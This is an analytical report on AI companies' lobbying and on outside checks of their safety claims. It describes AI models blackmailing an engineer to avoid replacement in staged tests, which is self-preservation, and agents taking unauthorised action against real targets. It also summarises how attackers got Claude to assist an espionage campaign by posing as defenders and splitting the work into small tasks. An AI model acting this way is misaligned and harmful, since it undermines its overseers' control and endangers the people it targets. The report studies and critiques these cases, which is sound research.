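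Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made this objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected with others in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. He pointed out that judges would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but the bill had no matching requirement for harm to the public. Bullock viewed the bill more favorably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought it was weaker on rulemaking and emergency powers. He also warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

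Sacks, by contrast, said that the draft's lower threshold for a frontier system would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework used a low computing threshold but covered only companies that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft kept those conditions, few start-ups would be covered.

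Anthropic had an unusual reason to fear executive power. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without any process designed for such suspensions. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company. That is a legitimate argument for judicial review, but it doesn't explain why auditors should go unlicensed or why states should give up their own rules.

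Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, replied on October 18. He conceded that the preemption wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to prevent evaluator shopping. Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and judged it inadequate, saying it treated a fundamental mistake as a set of drafting problems.

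Cimino defended the thresholds by saying they came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks companies must plan for and document. Using the same numbers to decide when the government may stop a model is much more restrictive, particularly when the danger must also be imminent. The attack on Hugging Face would not have come close to meeting the thresholds. The draft would at least have required a company to report such an incident, and it would have let a court halt a model used only internally. Mowshowitz considered that court power a big improvement on earlier proposals.

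### Lobbyists, election money and a children's coalition

Companies also try to influence laws in ways that involve little or no research. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It started from a low base, having spent less than $1 million on federal lobbying in 2024, when OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Meta about $24 million. In California, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies favourable to data centres, an ordinary commercial interest.

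Election money has gone to both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state regulation of AI and chose Bores as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections but later took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz saw this as a sign that opposition to regulation was weakening, though Meta may have had another reason. Meta has also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, a lobbying group, according to Obsolete.

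OpenAI also backed a child-safety coalition, and some of the groups the coalition had recruited were surprised to learn that it was linked to the company. In Yandle's terms, these groups were Baptists who didn't know that a bootlegger had recruited them. The policies may still be good, and OpenAI openly supports some child-safety rules, including California's bill on companion chatbots. But legislators give weight to children's advocates partly because they assume those advocates are independent of the industry. When a company scientist testifies under the company's name, listeners can at least give the testimony less weight because of the employer.

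### How well each charge fits

Neither charge fits every company, and the documented requests give less support to the charge that companies want to shut out start-ups. All the main American bills exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. Lehane wrote that federal rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI's warnings about Chinese open-weight models fit the charge better, but its published requests for safety legislation do not include limits on those models.

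Meta's record best fits the charge that AI companies want weaker regulation. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and spent heavily on elections. But it argued mainly that rules would hurt innovation, so its record is poor evidence for the charge that companies use safety research to weaken laws. Google asked for preemption in 2025 and signed the European code despite objections, which suggests a milder preference for weaker regulation. Microsoft signed the code and did not ask for preemption in 2025, so its positions on these measures support neither charge.

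The charge that OpenAI has tried to weaken regulation fits its record in 2024 and 2025 well, but it fits less well in 2026, when the company backed compulsory audits and state laws that bind it. Its most consistent aim since 2025 has been a single national standard, whether Congress writes one or the states converge on it. OpenAI may have shifted in 2026 because its own models alarmed it, as Lehane says, or because it judged that some regulation had become inevitable, and its endorsements would look the same in either case.

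Anthropic is the hardest to classify. It opposed the moratorium on state laws when other companies wanted preemption, and it has supported duties that its rivals resisted. But it has also repeatedly tried to limit the powers needed to enforce those duties, in SB 1047, reportedly in the Senate talks, and in its own draft. This resembles corrosive capture, but no federal law has resulted, so nobody can yet show that it harmed the public. Bullock expects Congress to consider stronger audit bills in the coming months. If Anthropic mainly fears that a president might abuse the power to shut down its models, it should have little objection to licensing the auditors.

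## Whether company findings hold up when outsiders check them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thought the caution reasonable because OpenAI did not know what it had built.

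Sceptics have long compared AI companies' warnings to the one OpenAI gave about GPT-2, but that warning was mostly a prediction of how other people would behave. Anthropic's recent warnings include more claims that outsiders can check. The best known are about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, and a test in which a model resorted to blackmail.

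### Mythos and the thousands of flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to a group of organisations that would use it to repair their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the technical case. It described previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and reported that the model could write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

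Within days, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the model, according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*. Even Sacks said the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously, though he added that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics".

The team gave the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked it to look for a security flaw. The model could run the program to test possible flaws. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

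The best evidence in the post was a comparison with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits and succeeded twice. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond a much less serious crash.

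The evidence for "thousands" of severe flaws was weaker. Contractors checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the other reports were equally accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic's procedure was to send the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

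The team withheld most of the details because software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the others would have helped attackers. It acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, it published digital fingerprints of the unpublished reports. Readers can later use these to confirm that the reports existed in April and have not been altered, but not that their contents are correct.

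Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, pointed out that Anthropic had left out the rate of false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to be real), a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) quotes her saying that the vague language "clearly obscures evidence" and asking whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment.

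She was right about most of this. The post did address false positives for memory errors, because an automatic tool can confirm those. It gave no false-positive rate for the thousands of other reports. Its measured comparisons were with older Claude models, and it omitted how many hours people spent checking.

Some critics were careless too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* fairly objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reviews. But it also said the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux, when Anthropic's post described working exploits that let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine.

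### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73 percent of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

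A newer version of Mythos Preview did better. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on the industrial simulation. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the company network.

These simulations were easier than real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could also partly be luck.

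Senator Mark Warner described an exercise in which the National Security Agency used Mythos to probe its own classified networks, and he cited it in arguing for mandatory testing before release. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* corrected online claims, based on his account, that AI had hacked the agency. It also reported that a Trump administration directive had cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos, including AISI's.

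The most useful overall assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It distinguishes between finding flaws and exploiting them, which much of the public debate had treated as one ability. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

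Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI's estimate was less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Four sets of tests accounted for much of the jump. Anthropic had created one and supported the development of two others, so only AISI's simulations had no Anthropic involvement. There is no sign that anyone rigged the tests, and two of the sets use real flaws from widely used software. AISI's results also support the estimate. But a lawmaker who treated the index as fully separate confirmation would be counting some of Anthropic's own work twice.

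### Whether Mythos finds more flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This rise seems to support Anthropic strongly, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many more flaws too if people had spent that much on them.

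The maintainers of curl, a small and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they received Mythos's findings. One of the five flaws Mythos reported was real, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Both accounts may be accurate, because a program that other scanners have recently searched has fewer flaws left to find.

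Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reported that an open-weight model costing $4.29 a run beat Mythos. Mythos was right in 80 percent of its reports but found only about 14 percent of the known flaws. However, Semgrep sells a competing scanner. It also acknowledged that it scored Mythos by a different method from the other models and that Mythos was set up to look for a wider range of problems. The result is a reason to doubt that Mythos is always the best choice, but it isn't a sound basis for ranking the models.

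In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further than this evidence allows, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's conclusion that the size of the gain is unclear seems closer to the truth. Mythos Preview does appear to waste less of people's time. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, complained that AI models report flaws whether or not the code has any, but found a clear improvement in Mythos Preview. The model can often show that a flaw is real by building a working exploit.

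### How many flaws were real

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supplied some of the missing figures on May 22. It reported that the model had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software and rated them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and confirmed 62.4 percent as high or critical.

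The checks answered Khlaaf's question about false positives reasonably well, and the result was favorable. The severity ratings held up less well. The checkers kept about 69 percent of the confirmed flaws in the top two categories, whereas Anthropic had reported 89 percent exact agreement on severity in April. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the April figure would have led readers to expect fewer downgrades. Even after correcting for the checkers' findings, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, so its claim of "thousands" still held.

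The severity ratings fell further when the people who maintain the software rated the flaws themselves. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public record of reported flaws about five months after the launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. Maintainers may sometimes play down problems in their own work, but they also know how people use their software, information that a model reading the code may lack.

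Garrity, who works for a security data company, found bookkeeping problems too. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while its detailed record listed 202. The record also listed 245 withdrawn reports, and because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, he doubted Anthropic's latest figure of 91.4 percent real flaws. This argument is weaker than it looks because maintainers had not yet resolved most of the 2,736 entries, and withdrawing a bad report is quicker than fixing a real flaw. The withdrawals made up 9 percent of the entries, which would be consistent with Anthropic's figure, although they came after human checking that should already have removed many errors.

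A recording of an internal Microsoft meeting provides some of the best evidence that the findings mattered in practice. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, viewed the recording, in which Microsoft engineers discussed Mythos in mid-May 2026. One asked whether the model had lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager answered "Yes". In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Another manager described the flaws found across Microsoft's products as "not profound and exotic, but they're real", and said many were exploitable.

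The managers were deciding how to use their staff's time, so they had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But they didn't compare Mythos with another model given the same effort, and Microsoft used its own severity ratings in its counts. ProPublica reported that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws on July 14, three times the record it set in June. Nobody has shown how many of those flaws Mythos found.

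Microsoft's engineers worked to a deadline of May 31, which one manager called the day when "the rest of the world will have caught up". By late July it was still unclear whether hackers had exploited any of the flaws Mythos had found. Microsoft's experience confirms that the flaws existed and took longer to repair than to find, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to forecast that attackers would soon have similar tools.

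### The espionage report

Anthropic's report of November 2025 gave outsiders much less to test. The company said it had detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and notified the targets it could identify. It said the attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People stepped in at a few decision points, such as approving the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The attackers broke into only a few of the roughly 30 targets.

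The claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain whether it had counted commands, hours or stages of the attack. Each would give a different number. If an AI agent sends 1,000 routine commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has taken more than 99 percent of the actions, but the attack might have failed without the person. Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day later. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

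Security researchers objected most to the lack of technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or malicious files that an attacker used. Other organisations could have searched their own records for these and perhaps found traces of the same group. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, thought existing defences would probably catch the attackers' tools, since most were ordinary open-source software. Common tools also leave few distinctive traces, which makes the omission a little easier to understand. Anthropic may have shared more privately with the targets and the authorities, but other defenders could not check its account from what it published.

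Without waiting for confirmation, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote on social media that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played" by people who wanted regulatory capture, and repeated his accusation about open-weight models.

Neither man engaged much with the evidence. The campaign was a serious crime, but it mostly failed, and Claude sometimes invented credentials, so it was weak evidence that AI would destroy anyone. LeCun did not identify an error in the report.

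Later evidence has made the report on the 2025 campaign more plausible without confirming it. *Shaking Pandora's Box*, an article from Louisiana State University, describes a 2026 report by Google's threat intelligence group about attackers who used AI to find a new flaw, write an exploit for it and prepare a large attack. Google is a competitor with its own data on attacks, so its report is useful support for the general claim that criminals and spies use AI in this way. But it covers a different attack, so it can't confirm who was behind the 2025 campaign or how much of the work Claude did.

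AISI's measurements offer limited evidence about how automated the campaign was. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month it detected the campaign, would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI limited the model's computing budget, so this estimate probably understates its ability. A model at about that level could plausibly do many short tasks while people made the larger decisions, which is roughly what Anthropic described. It would have been much less likely to run a whole campaign on its own.

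The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence that AI agents can carry out an intrusion with little human direction, because the victim found it before OpenAI did. But those agents were newer and more capable than anything the Chinese group could have used. The public evidence about the Chinese group's campaign still comes almost entirely from Anthropic, so the 80 to 90 percent figure should carry little weight in a law or a speech.

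### The blackmail test

People disagree about what the blackmail result means, but nobody seriously disputes that the model did what Anthropic reported. The testers set up their fictional company so that Claude Opus 4 had little choice except to threaten the engineer or accept its replacement. It blackmailed the engineer in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new model would share its values. Anthropic also reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers by email.

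A staged scenario like this can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and that its training has not reliably prevented it. It can also show what makes the behaviour more or less common, if the testers change one detail at a time. It can't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, because that requires records of ordinary use.

In June 2025 Anthropic followed up on this result with *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goals and the company's could be enough to lead to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues wrote that they knew of no such case in real use.

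The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious test, but it is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what determines its behaviour.

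Mashable suggested that the original test was closer to "digital entrapment" than to genuine misbehaviour. Entrapment matters more in a trial than in a safety test, because a court has to decide whether a person deserves punishment, while a developer wants to know what the model will do under pressure. But the objection is fair when someone describes the test without mentioning how it was set up.

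A more careful criticism from AISI, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers cared for the animals, expected them to succeed, and treated a few striking combinations of signs as evidence of grammar. Later analysis suggested that the apes were often copying their trainers.

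Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers were in danger of repeating these mistakes. Without denying the risk, they criticised studies that relied on anecdotes, lacked a clear hypothesis or a proper control condition, and used words like "scheming" or "pretending" as though the model had human motives. They wanted researchers to say in advance what result would count against their theory, and to compare the condition that produced the alarming behaviour with one that differed only in the supposed cause.

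The June study meets some of these demands better than the system card does. It reports rates over many runs, covers several developers' models and varies the supposed causes. It does less to show whether the model was acting to preserve itself or continuing a story whose details pointed towards blackmail. That difference might not matter to a company deploying an AI agent, since the victim would receive the same threat, but it should matter to a lawmaker trying to predict how future models will behave. The two tendencies would probably respond to different safeguards.

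Other researchers have reproduced the blackmail behaviour. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) ran Anthropic's scenario 66,600 times on ten models. Without new safeguards, the models resorted to blackmail in about 39 percent of runs on average. When Gomez gave them a way to report the problem, with a guaranteed pause and independent review, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

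The experiment supports both Anthropic and its critics. The behaviour was not just a product of one laboratory's test, but it depended heavily on the model having no acceptable alternative, as the critics suspected. The experiment also used Anthropic's scenario, so it can't show how models would behave in a very different one.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that harmful conduct by AI models is not confined to tests set in fictional companies. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. The incident did not replicate the blackmail test, since the agents were doing a different job under different conditions, but it weakens the argument that models misbehave only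 when a tester gives them a role to play.

### Which kinds of claim last

In all these cases, outsiders have mostly confirmed the narrowest claims, that a particular flaw existed or that a model did a particular thing in a test. Anyone with access can repeat such an observation, and a company that made one up would run a large risk of being caught. Comparisons between models have held up fairly well where outsiders could run the same test on each model, as AISI did.

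Claims have held up less well when they depended on the developer's own scale or unit of counting. Maintainers disagreed with Claude's ratings of which flaws were serious, and nobody outside Anthropic can reconstruct the 80 to 90 percent figure. Forecasts have been the hardest to check. GPT-2 did not cause the harm OpenAI feared, and defenders received Mythos's findings before its effect on attackers was clear. In both cases, the company's precautions may have changed the outcome. A lawmaker could therefore accept that Mythos writes far better exploits than its predecessors and still want separate evidence about how many hospitals or banks will be harmed as a result.

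Three prominent cases are too few to estimate how often company research is right, and these three are especially unrepresentative. All come from Anthropic, and outsiders checked them because they were alarming and famous. Anthropic probably also took more care over findings it knew people would examine. Most results in system cards get no such attention. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to list every safety claim that several developers made over a year and try to reproduce a random selection. The selection would need to include reassuring claims, because a false statement that a model is safe could do more damage than an exaggerated warning and is much less likely to make the news.

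## Whether working for a developer changes what is studied and published

A safety finding can pass every outside check and still mislead lawmakers if the company chose what its researchers studied. An employer can shape evidence without anyone falsifying a result, by choosing which questions its staff study, how they design their tests and which results they may release. In medicine, researchers have found that sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than independent studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. The measurements for AI are much cruder, and most concern research topics rather than conclusions.

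### Which questions companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then judged which of the rest were really about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and sorted them into eight categories.

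Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, the companies wrote 30 percent of all the generative AI papers but received 60 percent of the citations, 119,845 against the universities' 78,858. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' influence came mostly from work on testing and on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

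Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harm their products do after release. In their search, high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The gap is small, so universities share most of the neglect. The gap was wider for misinformation, with 53 university papers and 8 company papers. Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, made up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up, but they have less reason to study how persuasive a chatbot is.

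The count leaves out the safety tests in system cards, and it missed an OpenAI paper that had 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues also estimated that only 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release, but they saw little difference between companies and universities. University researchers may avoid the subject because they can't get the data. Research therefore does seem to concentrate on pre-release testing, but working for a developer doesn't obviously explain why.

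*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an older and narrower survey, looked at why companies might prefer some research questions. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 24 percent about interpreting what happens inside a model. None was specifically about the safety of several AI systems interacting, or about limiting the damage from a model that its developer doesn't trust.

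Research on human feedback began as safety work, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study some other subjects, including deliberate demonstrations of AI deception and similar behaviour. Anthropic arguably did this kind of research in its 2025 blackmail experiments, despite the weak commercial incentive. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, and they may attract researchers who already want to study those risks. If so, researchers' interests could explain both where they work and what they study.

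Companies also influence what is studied through which staff they keep. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The staff figures are his estimate, made after he had resigned. If they are about right, OpenAI lost nearly half the people who might have studied this kind of safety question, without having to forbid the research.

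### Company money in universities

Lawmakers who distrust company researchers often turn to professors, but technology companies fund many professors. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the published records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine the funding history of 149 professors, and 77 of those had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. The 77 were 52 percent of the professors whose funding history was known and 29 percent of all the professors. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 whose funding history was known (58 percent) had received such funding.

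The same tables show that 48 of 83 professors working on AI in general had received company money, or 58 percent, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. Companies seem to have funded AI researchers widely rather than singling out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence anyone. They also counted funding from any point in a career, and did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from the others.

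Funding could still change what a field studies without changing any researcher's views. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this industrial selection in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose ten honest researchers study why people share false stories online, five focusing on users' habits and five on the platform's design. If a company funds only the five who study habits, they can run larger studies, publish more and train more students. A few years later, most of the prominent work will be about users, although nobody has altered a result.

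*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. In 49 percent of the papers, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough for the journal's rules to call for disclosure, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20 percent of the papers. The missing affiliations in the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy are the same fault on a much smaller scale.

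Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. This may be because researchers who study users' behaviour need the companies' data more. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the companies caused the difference.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers AI research as a whole, using the acknowledgements in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The funded papers were more likely to be highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another. Direct company funding appears much less common in these data than the professors' career histories might suggest, though authors don't always acknowledge a funder.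 The data end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

AI researchers usually measure results with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that produce a score for each model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the benchmarks that people call safety tests measure anything different from general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

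They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, and one near zero would mean they were unrelated. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent.

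Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' capability. The correlation was 82 percent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 percent for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. But the correlations were low or negative for several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they scored higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

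One of their examples shows that how well calibrated a model appears can depend on the formula used. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that when it is 70 percent sure, it is right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another answers with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across real language models, the Brier score had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

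A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. A medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers is safer in one respect, even if the improvement came from a larger model. But the company can't credit that improvement to its safety research. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind made a related mistake when it reported results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only as a comparison.

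The paper is better evidence that safetywashing is possible than that working for a developer causes it, because Ren and colleagues did not compare benchmarks built by companies with those built by universities. They blame some of the confusion on public relations, but also on academics who describe ordinary AI research as safety work to win grants, and on a habit of accepting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research.

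Later work has fixed some of these faults and found others. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks defined in advance. They also warned that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

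Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one benchmark, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline score gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five real models that could tell the difference to some extent.

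Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company might look careful or careless depending on which one it chose to report. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety with seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. This is a warning to critics too, since correlations from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, could also change as new models appear. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more, the opposite of what a company would want to advertise.

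The clearest example of a company's choices favouring its product comes from social media. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found that Meta's researchers had used a lenient statistical threshold when they reported that Facebook improved well-being. The researchers used a stricter one in joint studies with academics on the 2020 election, where the results could have embarrassed Meta. One of these studies estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 percent, which was not significant after correction but would have passed the lenient test. The stricter method was reasonable, because researchers who test many outcomes will find some effects by chance. The problem is the difference in standards, which a reader of only one of the studies would not have noticed.

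### What drug trials can and can't tell us about AI

Medicine has much better evidence about the effect of funding because researchers can compare large numbers of similar trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* summarises a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review pooled 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 27 percent more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a type of drug worked, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials to do so.

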